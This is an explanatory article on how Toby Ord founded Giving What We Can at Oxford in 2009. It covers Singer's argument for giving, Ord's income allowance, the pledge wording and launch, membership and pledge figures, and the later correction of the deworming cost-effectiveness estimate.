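# The founding of Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009

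## What did Toby Ord promise to give away, and why?

Toby Ord, an Australian moral philosopher, promised to live on a fixed yearly personal allowance and give away what he earned above it. His promise went further than the one he asked of members of Giving What We Can, the society he launched at Balliol College, Oxford, in November 2009. Members publicly pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* reports that 11,409 people in 121 countries have made the pledge.

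### Singer's pond and Unger's variations

The reasoning behind the promise goes back to Peter Singer, another Australian philosopher, who wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* in 1972 in response to famine in Bengal. Most people already agreed that giving to famine relief was a good thing to do. Singer wanted to show that it was a duty, and to show it without assuming utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. His argument runs as follows:

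1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to prevent it.
3. By giving to effective aid organisations, we can prevent such suffering and death at the cost of things that matter far less.
4. So we ought to give, and we act wrongly if we do not.

Singer supported the second premise with an example. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it, and wading in to save the child will muddy the passer-by's clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must wade in, and the premise explains why, because muddy clothes are far less important than a child's life.

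The third premise depends on what counts as comparable. A later restatement, BBVA OpenMind's *The argument for an obligation to assist*, suggests stylish clothes, expensive dinners, exotic holidays and private schooling as things that may not be, and leaves readers some room to disagree. A person need not be a utilitarian to accept that at least some of these matter less than the poverty that the same money could relieve.

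In *Global poverty and the demands of morality*, Ord (2014) spelled out how far the duty reaches. The same premises apply again after each gift, and they stop applying only when another gift would require a truly serious sacrifice or leave the giver too poor to keep the job that pays for the giving. Ord argued that anyone who rejects the second premise to escape this result must accept that we may sometimes let other people die to secure extra luxuries for ourselves. He found that far harder to believe than Singer's conclusion.

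Many readers feel that a stranger in another country differs from a child in a pond. The stranger is far away and belongs to another culture, other people could help instead, the emergency never ends, and a long, untidy chain of causes connects the cheque to the life. The philosopher Peter Unger (1996) named Singer as a leading influence on his book *Living High and Letting Die*. In it, he constructed a version of the pond case for each of these differences and argued that our judgement stays the same. A critic can still reply that several differences together might excuse not helping, even if no single one does.

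### The essay question of 2005

Ord had to confront these arguments in 2005, when he was studying for the BPhil, Oxford's graduate degree in philosophy, and had fourteen weeks of winter to write a set of examination essays. One topic was whether we ought to forgo a luxury whenever we can thereby enable someone's life to be saved. In *Opening Keynote at the EAG San Francisco 2016* (Ord and MacAskill, 2016), Ord recalled that the answer seemed obviously to be yes until he applied it to himself. There is always another life to save, so perhaps he could never have any luxuries. He spent a couple of weeks on the question, reading Singer and Unger, and committed to donating most of his money over his life and living on a limited income. He also answered yes in the essay, according to a 2011 profile in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that the donor network Bolder Giving reprinted.

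An earlier prompt came when Ord was an undergraduate. The journalist Flintoff reported in *Why you should give your cash away, like us*, a December 2010 *Times* article, that when Ord made idealistic remarks about politics, people would ask why he did not give all his money to Africa. This usually shut him up. A friend later gave him a vast book that compared medical treatments by cost and effect, and he found that some did 10,000 times as much good as others for the same money.

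Ord made such comparisons in years of healthy life, each equal to one year lived in full health. Health economists measure the years that a treatment gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and the years that disease takes away in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Both measures count illness as well as death, so ten years with a condition that removes half of a person's health count as five healthy years lost. In *Dr. Toby Ord*, an interview with Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, in the week after the launch, Ord said that the body that assesses medicines for Britain's National Health Service would pay up to £30,000 for one healthy year. Abroad he found treatments that provided a year for £3,000, for £300, for £30, and eventually for about £2. Singer's third premise is very hard to deny when a donor can give somebody a year of healthy life for less than the price of a pint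 of beer.

### A budget in place of a verdict on every purchase

If it is wrong to buy a luxury whenever the money could save a life, every purchase has to be judged. Ord told the BBC for its December 2010 profile, *Toby Ord*, that at first he would stand in the supermarket agonising over whether to buy a more expensive breakfast cereal, which he called "a road to a nervous breakdown". He described the cereal to Flintoff as his first idea of what giving would be like, so he may have feared this more than he experienced it. To avoid it, he worked out at the start of the year what he could live on and treated the rest as not his. After a year he would ask whether he could manage on less or was pushing himself too hard.

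Ord's academic work offers a justification for this. Consequentialism is the view that what we ought to do depends only on how good the results are. In its most familiar form, act-consequentialism, an act is right if it would lead to a better outcome than any alternative. In *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, Ord (2008) developed a broader form, global consequentialism, which applies the same test directly to everything, including rules, motives, institutions and ways of making decisions. To compare two things, we ask what would happen if each of them filled the same role. For example, a person could weigh every purchase against saving a life, or could set a yearly budget. The better method is whichever would lead to better results if the person lived by it. Constant weighing can lead to worse results than a budget, even though each decision aims at the best purchase.

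One example in the paper is similar to the cereal case. A person who knows she is weak-willed must choose between two plans. The first would do a tiny amount of good if she resisted every temptation, but would end in calamity if she gave in once. The second would do neither good nor harm. Ord thought it better for her to choose the second, because advice should take account of what she will really do. A budget similarly makes allowance for someone who expects to tire.

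The 2008 conference version of the paper does not mention an allowance or a commitment to give. The connection comes from *Giving What We Can*, a University of Oxford case study of the effects of Ord's research. According to the case study, the paper, which Ord first drafted in 2006, convinced him that long-term commitments matter more than individual acts as objects of moral assessment. A single commitment spares the giver endless small decisions, and second-guessing the effects of each purchase is largely futile anyway. Focusing on commitments also helps explain what is wrong with never giving. An act-consequentialist who looks through the spending of someone who gives nothing will struggle to find which coffee or jacket was the wrong act, but the missing commitment is easy to identify.

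The university wrote this account for a national assessment that rewards research with effects outside academia, so it had a reason to present the paper as leading directly to the charity. The dates do not quite fit either, since Ord says he made his resolution in 2005, before the first draft. He did already have the underlying idea. In his thesis *Consequentialism and decision procedures* (2005), Ord examined the reply that consequentialism tells us to decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, and considered that this might mean giving up calculation altogether. His doctoral thesis, *Beyond action* (2009), extended the idea to motives and character.

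### Why £20,000 and not less?

Any fixed allowance can be criticised as arbitrary or too generous to the giver. Ord told the BBC that he was living on no less than the median person in Britain, whose income he put at £18,000. Singer's premises seem to require him to live on less. In *How Many Lives Should I Save?*, the Oxford ethicist Savulescu published Ord's calculations for someone who earned a median salary but lived like a graduate student. The first reader to comment asked why one should not go further and live like a person who has recently lost a job and counts every cent. Amy Berg (2023) similarly found that effective altruists, whose movement later grew up around such giving, have a clear standard for where to give, which is wherever it does the most good, but no equally principled standard for how much.

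Ord distinguished what morality requires from what it is useful to ask of people. In the 2014 chapter he granted that a very high public demand might backfire and lead people to give less. An achievable standard, such as ten per cent, might therefore do more for the poor, even if people have a deeper duty to give more than that. He argued that such a duty could be real despite being strict, because morality already forbids an innocent man who faces execution to escape by killing the officer who comes to arrest him, and that is a far greater sacrifice than giving up most of an income. He also thought large gifts were psychologically possible. A person can set up a standing order in a moment of moral clarity, after which cancelling it becomes the hard thing to do, and can make backing out harder still by announcing the commitment in public. He told the BBC that there was a strong obligation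 to give some money away, "but I wouldn't like to say how much".

This defends having a line, and having a lenient one for the public, but it doesn't explain why the line should be £20,000. Under global consequentialism, the best allowance is the one that would lead to the most good over a whole career, taking into account the risk that the giver burns out and stops. Nobody can work that out in advance, which gives Ord a reason to review the figure every year. After the first year he lowered it to £18,000.

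Ord's private rule of keeping a fixed allowance also has an advantage over a flat percentage, because the share given away rises with income. Someone who keeps £20,000 gives 39 per cent of a £33,000 salary and two-thirds of a £60,000 one. Ord and two colleagues later defended a flat ten per cent as a minimum. Eamon Aloyo (2023) criticised that figure and argued that the share should rise with income.

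### Do the figures add up?

At the launch, Ord was 30 and earned £33,000 a year. He told Cherwell that he had capped his spending at £20,000 and expected to earn £1.5 million by the age of 65, based on the average pay of an Oxford don. He would give away about £1 million of this, which he estimated would buy 500,000 years of healthy life. His wife, Bernadette Young, a doctor, set her own allowance at £25,000.

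Thirty-five years at £20,000 come to £700,000, which leaves £800,000 for charity. The BBC, however, reported that Ord thought he would need about £500,000 over his lifetime, or roughly £14,300 a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Oxford Academic Sticks With Student Lifestyle to Enable Giving* (2009) relayed another version from an Australian newspaper, in which he would give 10 per cent of his salary plus any wages above about £20,000. The 10 per cent could apply to his whole salary or only to the first £20,000.

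| Rule, applied to £1.5m over 35 years | Kept | Given |
|---|---|---|
| Keep £20,000 a year | £700,000 | £800,000 |
| Keep £18,000 a year | £630,000 | £870,000 |
| Give a tenth of the first £20,000 and everything above it | £630,000 | £870,000 |
| Give a tenth of the whole salary and everything above £20,000 | £550,000 | £950,000 |
| Lifetime figures in the BBC profile | £500,000 | £1,000,000 |

The rule that adds a tenth of the whole salary comes closest to the published totals, within £50,000 on each side, but it rests on the weakest evidence, a short news item summarising another paper's story.

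Tax can explain part of the gap. In the calculations that Savulescu published, Ord deducted the gift from pre-tax pay and applied tax only to what the giver kept. If the £20,000 was also a pre-tax figure, income tax and national insurance at 2009 rates would have left him about £15,700 a year to spend, or £550,000 over 35 years. That is close to the £500,000 he said he needed, although the gifts would still total only £800,000. His first year's giving is consistent with this reading. He gave £15,000 from savings and £10,000 from earnings. Gift Aid, which lets British charities reclaim basic-rate tax on donations, raises the £10,000 to £12,500, close to the £13,000 difference between his salary and his allowance.

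Later reports, however, give the allowance after tax. The profile that Bolder Giving reprinted put it at $28,000, and a *Sunday Times* article quoted in Giving What We Can's *Oxford don sparks floods of charity cash* (2012) put it at £18,000. If the original £20,000 was before tax, the cut to £18,000 raised the amount Ord could spend. If both figures were after tax, he would have needed about £26,000 of salary a year to cover the original allowance, and less than £600,000 of the £1.5 million would have remained for charity. None of the reports makes clear whether the £20,000 was before or after tax, or whether the £1.5 million was before tax. The binding part of the promise was the yearly allowance, and the £1 million is best read as a round estimate.

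### The private resolution and the public promise

Giving What We Can's *Our History* dates Ord's decision to commit a large part of his income to 2009, but Ord dates it to 2005. Some evidence supports his date. Flintoff reported that Ord had written about his plans on his blog in 2005 and that strangers had written back wanting to do the same. Will MacAskill, who later founded the society with him, remembered hearing of the commitment when they met in the spring of 2009, months before the launch. Ord was then living on £9,000 a year as a graduate student, saving £2,000 and donating another £2,000. These accounts are all recollections, and none gives an amount that Ord resolved in 2005 to live on. In 2009 he set that amount, gained an audience for his commitment and, with his first academic salary, began to earn substantially more than he planned to keep.

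The best first-hand record of what he gave after that is still the BBC's account of the first year, when he gave £25,000. In December 2019 the news site Vox reported that he had given £106,000 in total, or 28 per cent of his income. That averages a little over £10,000 a year for the ten years since the launch. To reach £1 million by 65, he would have to give more than three times that amount in each remaining year.

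## Who turned the promise into an organisation, and how was it launched?

Ord told Cherwell in the week of the launch that after he wrote about his plans on his blog in 2005, strangers got in touch to ask "how do I join up?" In 2006 he decided to set up an organisation for them. He recalled in his 2016 keynote with MacAskill that he wanted people to give more and to give more effectively, but didn't yet know how to set the organisation up. Over the next couple of years he discussed the idea with anyone in Oxford who would listen and revised it in response, while also working to finish his doctorate.

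On 6 April 2009, Arepo, a user of the utilitarian web forum Felicifia, posted the written version of a talk that Ord had been giving in Oxford (*An even more ambitious pledge*, 2009). By then the society had its name, its ten per cent threshold and a draft pledge.

The talk centred on a calculation about the Fred Hollows Foundation, a charity that treats cataract blindness. Ord went through its annual reports and found that it had received £24 million, in current money, by the time it cured its millionth patient, or £24 a person. He thought this estimate was cautious because it included the cost of setting up clinics and lens factories, and the charity quoted £10. If he earned an average of £40,000 over 35 years and kept about £10,000 a year, half the allowance he had settled on by November, he could give just over £1 million and cure 42,000 people, enough to form a line 21 kilometres long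 with two people to the metre. His wife, Bernadette Young, had made the same commitment, and he expected that together they would give about £2.5 million. Arepo later warned readers not to treat the numbers "too reverently", since organising such work costs more than the operation alone.

### The meeting in the graveyard

Ord met Will MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, a few weeks after handing in his doctoral thesis. MacAskill was taking the same graduate degree that Ord had taken and had an idea for a doctorate, and his supervisor told him to talk to Ord. They met in the graveyard of MacAskill's college, where they had planned to talk for an hour but talked for five. Ord talked about quality-adjusted life years, intestinal worms and the harm that different foods do to animals. MacAskill thought Ord was "literally insane" when he also brought up existential risk, the risk of human extinction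 or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

MacAskill was impressed that Ord had acted on Singer's argument. MacAskill had spent the previous summer raising funds for the aid charity Care International, talking all day about extreme poverty. In Oxford he then found many academics who accepted the case for giving but very few who did anything about it. After the meeting he dropped his other projects to work on the society. In a later interview with the University of Oxford, he said he had soon made a pledge like Ord's, to give away everything above £20,000 a year at 2009 Oxford prices.

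MacAskill said the launch came six months after the meeting, which would put the meeting around May. If he was right, the text that Arepo posted predates MacAskill's involvement, and the name, the threshold and most of the wording already existed when he joined. He contributed time and energy, and by his account the society's first 23 members came from about four years of Ord talking about the idea and six months of his own recruiting. Neither man has said how many of them he brought in himself. Others helped with the research. In a comment on Savulescu's blog post endorsing the society, one member described going through recent health and development economics with Ord and a few others to choose which charities to recommend.

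### The wording of the 2009 pledge

On the day of the launch, Cherwell's *Oxford academic promises £1m to charity* printed the 2009 pledge in full. Members begin by recognising that part of their income can do "a significant amount of good in the developing world". In the April draft they also recognised "that there is a moral obligation to do so", but Ord had cut those words by November. No source gives his reason, but the cut meant that people could join without accepting Singer's conclusion that giving is a duty. One defender of the society, commenting on Savulescu's post, argued that the case needs no moral language because most people already want to help others and this is one of the best ways to do it.

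Members then state that they can live well enough on a smaller income. Ord told the BBC that he had checked this for himself. As a student on £14,000 a year, he was among the richest 4 per cent of people in the world, even after allowing for lower prices in poor countries, and he would still have been in the richest 5 per cent after giving away a tenth.

The commitment runs "from today until the day I retire". Ord argued in the April text that a lifelong pledge shows people how much they can achieve, which a single year's donation does not. He also thought that his own decision would have been much harder after years of earning and spending a large salary, or with a mortgage on an expensive house. This is a good reason to ask people early, but they must then decide before they know what their lives will cost. In Cherwell's 2011 article *Students pledge future earnings to charity*, a second-year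 student asked what would happen if the signatories wanted children. Because the pledge is a percentage, the gift shrinks if the salary does, but it makes no allowance for a family's extra needs. Ord admitted in launch week that he might have to change his plans if he had a child.

Ord chose "at least ten percent" because it is a round figure with a long history as the Christian tithe, large enough to matter and affordable for nearly everyone. He thought most people would find the request bold but could see how to meet it. In its case study of his research, the University of Oxford added that people are more likely to give a tenth than to meet the stricter standards one might expect from a consequentialist.

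One of Savulescu's readers, a parent of three in a developing country, objected that a tenth is not "what we can", because it is very little for some people and a great deal for others. The reader preferred Singer's scale, which starts at around 5 per cent, rises to a third for the highest incomes and falls to 1 per cent for some donors in poorer countries. Ord's design accommodates people who can give more than a tenth, since 10 per cent is a minimum and he offered a second pledge to those who would rather give all their income above a fixed level. But anyone who could afford only 5 per cent could not join, and Ord told Flintoff that some people complained about this.

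The money goes to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it" against poverty in the developing world, and each member decides which those are. The society did not ask for the money itself. Members could support relief work, but also trade or high-level political advocacy, if they sincerely believed that these would do the most. To help them choose, Ord planned to assess charities at three levels of certainty:

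- what a charity claims to achieve for a given sum;
- what its public accounts imply, as in his Fred Hollows calculation;
- what the society could learn by questioning the charity in depth and perhaps visiting its programmes.

He thought this research might do more good than the pledges, because anyone could use it and because charities that wanted the members' money would have to show results.

Members end the pledge by declaring that they make it "freely, openly, and without regret". Ord wanted the promise to be public because he expected this to help people keep their word and encourage others to join. He also thought that a visible group would have more influence with governments and charities than scattered donors. The pledge has no penalty for stopping and no means of checking whether members keep it, so publicity was the only pressure on them to continue.

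### The launch at Balliol

Ord launched the society at Balliol College on the evening of Saturday 14 November 2009. *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*, which the University of Oxford published twelve years later, puts the founding in December, but Cherwell's launch-day report rules that out.

The guest speaker, Alan Fenwick of Imperial College London, described his charity's work against neglected tropical diseases. According to Philanthropy Impact's *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity*, Ord handed him a cheque for £10,000, money Ord had put aside for charity as a student. This was probably part of the £15,000 of savings Ord gave away in his first year.

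The 23 founding members included two of the best-known philosophers writing on poverty, Peter Singer and Thomas Pogge. Singer argues from a duty to prevent suffering, while Pogge, who teaches at Yale, argues that Western trade policies make rich countries complicit in poverty. Both could sign the pledge because it didn't specify why people should give. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster, development economists who measure the effects of health treatments in poor countries, also joined that month. The Oxford members included Benjamin Todd, who later started the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with MacAskill. In Cherwell's *Professor inspires wave of charitable donations*, from about the start of 2013, the manager of the Oxford branch said virtually all the early members were from Oxford. That is an overstatement, since Singer, Pogge, Kremer and Glennerster all worked at American universities.

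Three Oxford institutions helped the society with administration and hosted events: Balliol, the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks to humanity's future. Ord had been a research associate of the last two since 2006. Savulescu, the Uehiro Centre's director, publicly praised the project. He did not take the pledge then, but promised to give at least £10,000 a year once he had met his commitments to his children. Volunteers ran the society until it hired full-time staff in summer 2012.

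### Newspapers and their readers

The launch drew far more attention than its organisers expected. By Monday the American trade publication Inside Higher Ed had covered it in *Practicing What He Preaches* (2009), and the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists an interview with the Guardian on 17 November. Reporters liked the story but kept telling Ord that nobody else was really going to do this. Within days, 45 people from countries including Mexico, Germany and Canada had asked to sign up, and Ord sent out forms from his dining table. Many of them cannot have followed through, because with the founders they would have made 68 members, and a year later the society had 64.

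Fundraisers were less surprised by the idea. Lake (2009), in *Toby and the Tithers*, pointed out that many Christians, Jews and Muslims already gave away a tenth of their income, and that a church of 300 people in a part of the Midlands that was not rich had just raised £880,000 in gifts and pledges at a single event. Ord accepted the precedent, but he cared first about what happened to the money. He told Flintoff that religious traditions often treat that as secondary and value giving for what it does to the giver's soul.

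Newspapers presented the couple as models of austerity, with a sparsely furnished flat, no television, no car and dinner out once a fortnight. Some readers disliked them for it. The profile that Bolder Giving reprinted quoted Daily Mail readers who called them "a pair of freaks", guessed wrongly that they were expecting an inheritance, and remarked that such ideals are easier for a couple without children. Ord blamed the coverage for some of this. He said reporters wanted him to describe the life as hard, but he did not find it hard. He had recently lived on much less as a student, and he and Young together still had more to spend than most British households earned before tax.

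The most persistent criticism was that Ord was boasting. One Daily Mail reader wrote that the gesture would mean more "if you didn't crow about it", and both Flintoff and the BBC put the same point to Ord. He agreed that public giving can be annoying, but thought that people could do it without boasting and that staying silent had a drawback. People often told him that they would like to give but would feel like a "sucker" if nobody else did, and giving in private does not show them that others give. Singer attributed the hostility to the discomfort people feel when someone else's generosity challenges them to do something themselves.

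Ord's reply depends on publicity bringing in donors, and there is some evidence that it did. Strangers had responded to his blog in 2005, and Lee Bishop, who joined in 2010 and later became a manager at Amazon, had heard of the society through a BBC article. But the society gained only 41 members in the year after the launch, even with national press coverage.

### Who counts as a founder?

Later accounts credit different people. The University of Oxford's case study and its *1000 people match Oxford philosopher's '10% of future income' charity pledge* (2015) name only Ord. A photo caption in the Bolder Giving profile credits Ord and Young. Giving What We Can's own accounts differ too. Its answer to the question of how it started names Ord and MacAskill, and an older version of its history also leaves Young out. Its current history says all three launched it together.

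Ord came up with the idea, the name and the draft pledge, and had been working on them for about three years when he met MacAskill. If a founder is the person who conceives an organisation, that supports the accounts that name Ord alone. MacAskill has a good claim to be a co-founder in the ordinary sense of someone who builds an organisation before it opens. The launch reports in Cherwell and Philanthropy Impact do not mention him, and the fullest evidence for his role is what he and Ord said in 2016, while praising each other on stage. But Ord, who had the most to lose by sharing the credit, said that the project had taken off once MacAskill joined. By 2013 MacAskill was its vice-president.

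Young's role is the hardest to judge. She was the first person to join, according to a news story from the day after the launch, copied on a blog (Arbroath, *Oxford academic pledges to give £1m to charity during his life*, 2009), and she is still listed first among the society's members, ahead of her husband. She discussed the commitment with Ord from the beginning, set her own allowance and gave interviews alongside him. When a friend told her that Ord could afford to be generous because he had married a doctor, she replied that she was doing it too. None of these accounts describes what she did to organise the society. She was certainly a founding member, but she is called a founder only in the society's own later statements and one caption.

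Rubenstein (2016) writes in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* that MacAskill and Ord researched the cost-effectiveness of charities together in the mid-2000s. Both men say they first met in 2009. If so, they cannot have worked together then, and Rubenstein's account fits only Ord.

### Members, pledges and money

The society grew slowly at first. In 2013 MacAskill set targets of 1,000 members and half a billion dollars in pledges for the next few years, and the society had reached both by 2016.

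| Date | Members | Lifetime giving pledged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | 23 | no figure | Ord and MacAskill |
| December 2010 | 64 | £14 million | BBC |
| February 2011 | 80 | over $25 million | Bolder Giving |
| About January 2013 | 296 | £62.4 million | Cherwell |
| Later in 2013 | 326 | over $130 million | University of Oxford |
| July 2015 | 1,000 | over £270 million | University of Oxford |
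| 2016 | 2,014 | over $780 million | Rubenstein |
| Latest count | 11,476 | no figure | Giving What We Can |

The sums in the third column are forecasts of what members will give over their careers. Someone who earns £33,000, Ord's salary in 2009, and gives a tenth of it each year for 35 years will give £115,500. The forecast can include all of that on the day the person signs, before any money has reached a charity. For students, who made up over 40 per cent of those pledging by 2013, the forecast also depends on a guess about their future salaries.

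Such forecasts have varied widely. Less than a week after the launch, Cherwell reported that the society was already looking at figures like £40 million. A year later, the society had 64 members and the total was £14 million. In 2021 the university reported $2.5 billion in pledges from more than 7,000 people. It also highlighted a pledge by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to give away most of his fortune of about $20 billion. FTX went bankrupt the following year. On its fifteenth birthday, Giving What We Can had nearly 10,000 members and predicted lifetime donations of over $1 billion, less than half the 2021 figure despite the larger membership.

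Members have given much less than they have pledged. By 2016 they had donated $16 million, about 2 per cent of the amount pledged, though this low share partly reflects that most of them were near the start of their careers. Giving What We Can's latest count is $396 million, which includes gifts from people on shorter trial pledges but only covers donations the society knows about. In *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026), the society admitted that it could directly see the giving of only about 30 per cent of its pledgers. It had weak evidence that a large proportion of the rest were not meeting the pledge, and weaker, anecdotal evidence that many others were giving without recording it.

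## Why did the first pledge cover only global poverty?

Ord wanted donors to give where their money would do the most good, and in 2009 he believed that meant helping the world's poorest people. At the prices he quoted, Britain's health service would pay £30,000 for one year of healthy life, and the same money could buy 15,000 such years abroad at £2 each.

### Giving more and giving better

According to Ord, the good a donor does is the amount they give multiplied by the good each pound does. In his 2016 keynote with MacAskill, he gave the example of someone who gives ten times as much, to a charity ten times as effective, and so does a hundred times as much good. If someone earning £33,000 gives 1 per cent of it to a programme that provides a year of healthy life for £20, the gift pays for 16.5 such years, while 10 per cent given to a programme that provides one for £2 pays for 1,650.

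In launch week Ord told Cherwell that giving more and choosing charities better could together multiply what someone achieves by more than 1,000. Most of that increase has to come from the choice of charity. Someone who already gives 1 per cent of their income could multiply their giving by at most 100, by giving away everything, while Ord's estimates of the cost of a year of healthy life varied by a factor of 10,000 or more.

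He used the same calculation to estimate that £1 million would buy 500,000 years of healthy life, at £2 for each year. At £30,000 for each year, the same money would buy about 33 years.

The £30,000 is a ceiling rather than a typical cost. Ord (2013), in *Taking Charity Seriously*, a talk at Google, explained that the health service funds new drugs that cost less than £20,000 per healthy year, rejects those above £30,000 and looks at other considerations in between. He was therefore comparing the most that Britain would pay with the least that a donor might pay abroad. Even the £20,000 threshold left a gap of 10,000 to one. Ord worked out that £20,000 a year is about £2.30 an hour, so Britain was willing to pay roughly as much for an hour of healthy life as he thought would buy a year of it abroad.

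### Why health came first

Ord told Cherwell that the society concentrated on health because it was "a really effective area" and one he could analyse. He worried that other kinds of aid achieved little, or that harms such as dependence on aid outweighed the benefits.

Measuring benefits in years of healthy life also made it possible to compare very different treatments. In the Google talk, Ord began with two ways of helping blind people. A guide dog costs about $40,000, while about $20 cures someone whose blindness comes from trachoma, an eye infection, so the price of one dog would cure 2,000 people. He then compared ways of fighting HIV. From least to most good per pound, they were treating an AIDS-related cancer, providing antiretroviral drugs, preventing transmission from mother to child, and handing out condoms. Bed nets against malaria did more good per pound than any of these.

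He thought education, women's empowerment or peace might do more good than health, in which case the figures for health would show the least that a donor could achieve. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it works only if those figures are right.

Ord's focus on poverty came from Singer's argument about famine, not from a comparison of this kind. He then looked for the best way to help people in poverty.

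He planned to give his own money to three organisations: the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms; Stop TB, which fights tuberculosis; and the Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition. He gave the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative its cheque at the launch. Worms were his main example of a problem that was cheap to solve. More than a billion people had intestinal worms, the pills were simple to give, and in many regions almost everyone was infected, which made treatment even cheaper.

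Ord also considered political reform. He told Cherwell that ending the European Union's Common Agricultural Policy, which subsidises European farmers, would have "tremendously beneficial effects" and that a successful campaign would surely do more good than his donations. But he doubted that his money would be what made it succeed. If ending the subsidies would provide 100 million years of healthy life, his £1 million would have to raise the campaign's chance of success by half a percentage point to match the 500,000 years he expected from health charities. He had no way of knowing whether his money would have that effect.

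A more basic objection is that aid does not work at all. Ord investigated this claim in 2009, according to the University of Oxford. By early 2011 the society's website had answers to eight "persistent myths" about aid, according to the profile reprinted by Bolder Giving. In *Aid works (on average)*, Ord (2013) replied that the critics had looked at economic growth and left out the biggest successes, which were in health. He argued that some of these, such as the eradication of smallpox, were large enough to justify all the aid ever spent. An average that depends so heavily on a few successes is a poor guide to whether the next project will work. It is still useful to donors who can choose what to fund, because they can support health programmes and avoid the kind of aid with the weakest record.

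### What happened to the £2 figure?

The £2 almost certainly came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 reference work from a joint project of the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies. It listed treatment for intestinal worms at $3.41 per year of healthy life, or £2.07 at the launch-time exchange rate of about $1.65 to the pound. Ord quoted the $3.41 in the February 2011 profile that Bolder Giving reprinted.

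Later that year the American charity evaluator GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate and found five errors in it. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* put the corrected cost at $326.43, about 96 times the original estimate.

Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from curing one symptom, the mental impairment that roundworm causes in some children. Three of the errors exaggerated it:

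- **Severity.** The spreadsheet treated the impairment as almost half as bad as death, with a weight of 0.463 on a scale where death is 1. Someone had swapped two entries in an earlier table, and the correct weight was 0.024, the same as for anaemia.
- **Risk and illness.** The spreadsheet counted every child at risk as a sufferer, although only about 5 per cent of those at risk have the symptom.
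- **Population.** It took the number at risk among a million children and applied it to a group of about 209,000, which made the symptom look nearly five times as common again.

Together, the second and third errors made it appear that about 22 per cent of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had the impairment, when the true share was about 0.23 per cent. GiveWell noticed that at this rate the region would lose 11.2 million years of healthy life annually, while the official estimate of the loss from roundworm worldwide was 915,000. The remaining errors concerned another worm. The total cost rose by less than the individual mistakes might suggest because other symptoms, which the mistakes had exaggerated less, accounted for more of the benefit once the impairment's contribution shrank.

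The book also had a misplaced decimal point in its figure for schistosomiasis, the disease that gave Ord's first charity its name. It listed the cost as $3.36 to $6.92 per healthy year instead of $336 to $692.

GiveWell thought the corrected calculation was too pessimistic, partly because it left out long-term effects, and gave its own best guess of $30 to $80. The society accepted the correction. Giving What We Can's *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012) cited a launch estimate of around $5 per healthy year and replaced it with about $170. The new figure was based on a newer GiveWell estimate of $5,000 per life saved, with each life counted as 30 healthy years.

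The effect on Ord's claim is easy to calculate. At $1.65 to the pound, his £1 million was worth $1.65 million.

| Cost of a healthy year | Where the figure comes from | Healthy years for £1m | Multiple of what £1m buys at £30,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.41 | Original published estimate | 484,000 | 14,500 |
| $5 | Giving What We Can, at launch | 330,000 | 9,900 |
| $30 to $80 | GiveWell, 2011 best guess | 55,000 to 21,000 | 1,650 to 620 |
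| $170 | Giving What We Can, 2012 | 9,700 | 290 |
| $326 | Published estimate, corrected | 5,100 | 150 |

The corrected figure reduces the 500,000 years to about 5,000. The moral argument is still strong. At about £200, a healthy year is no longer cheaper than a pint of beer, but it still costs far less than Britain pays for one, and few luxuries at that price matter as much as a year of someone's health. The choice of charity also still makes a large difference.

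The correction is a more serious problem for Ord's method. He had searched a long list of estimates for the cheapest, and a treatment can top such a list because it is excellent or because somebody made a mistake in its favour. The book ranked treatment for intestinal worms second among the health measures it covered. Switching to the next entry would not solve the problem, since GiveWell had been able to check only the deworming figures in detail and did not know how many others were wrong.

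It also weakens the case for preferring health to political reform. If £1 million buys 5,000 healthy years instead of 500,000, the same money spent on the campaign against farm subsidies in the example above would have to raise the campaign's chance of success by only a hundredth as much to do equal good.

### The evidence on deworming since then

In 2012 the society still hoped that deworming was at least as good as bed nets. The deworming charities it recommended eventually handed their programmes over to governments, so two years of a charity's work might lead to many more years of treatment. Some researchers also thought official figures greatly understated the harm of schistosomiasis. There was no reliable estimate of either effect.

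Meanwhile, Cochrane, which assesses medical research, had reviewed 42 papers and found no significant evidence that deworming whole populations without testing them first improved children's weight, haemoglobin or school performance. Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, whose 2004 study had helped popularise deworming, disputed the finding on schooling. The society found their reply persuasive. Kremer was a member, but the society had reason to take him seriously anyway because he was a leading expert on the subject.

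The argument for deworming then shifted from health to income. A later post on the GiveWell blog explained that GiveWell recommended deworming because treated children might earn more as adults. Those gains are now also disputed. GiveWell assumed in its model that the extra income lasts for 40 years without declining, but Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* found that the gains in the main study behind the model shrink over time. According to Happier Lives Institute, GiveWell replied that it knew about the apparent decline but had strong prior reasons to expect lasting benefits and had already discounted the results heavily.

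Deworming is so cheap that it may still be a good use of money. But an argument based on later earnings doesn't support Ord's original claim, which was about years of healthy life.

### Widening the pledge

The society dropped the restriction to poverty in 2014, in two steps and for reasons unrelated to deworming. By June it had replaced the promise to fight poverty with a promise to "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come". The new wording covered people not yet born, so a member could now support work against existential risk, provided that it seemed the best way to help people in developing countries.

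The second change removed the geographical limit. Hutchinson (2014), who helped run the society, proposed it in October in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* and asked for comments. Under the new wording, members would give to whichever organisations could most effectively "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come". The society adopted it in early December.

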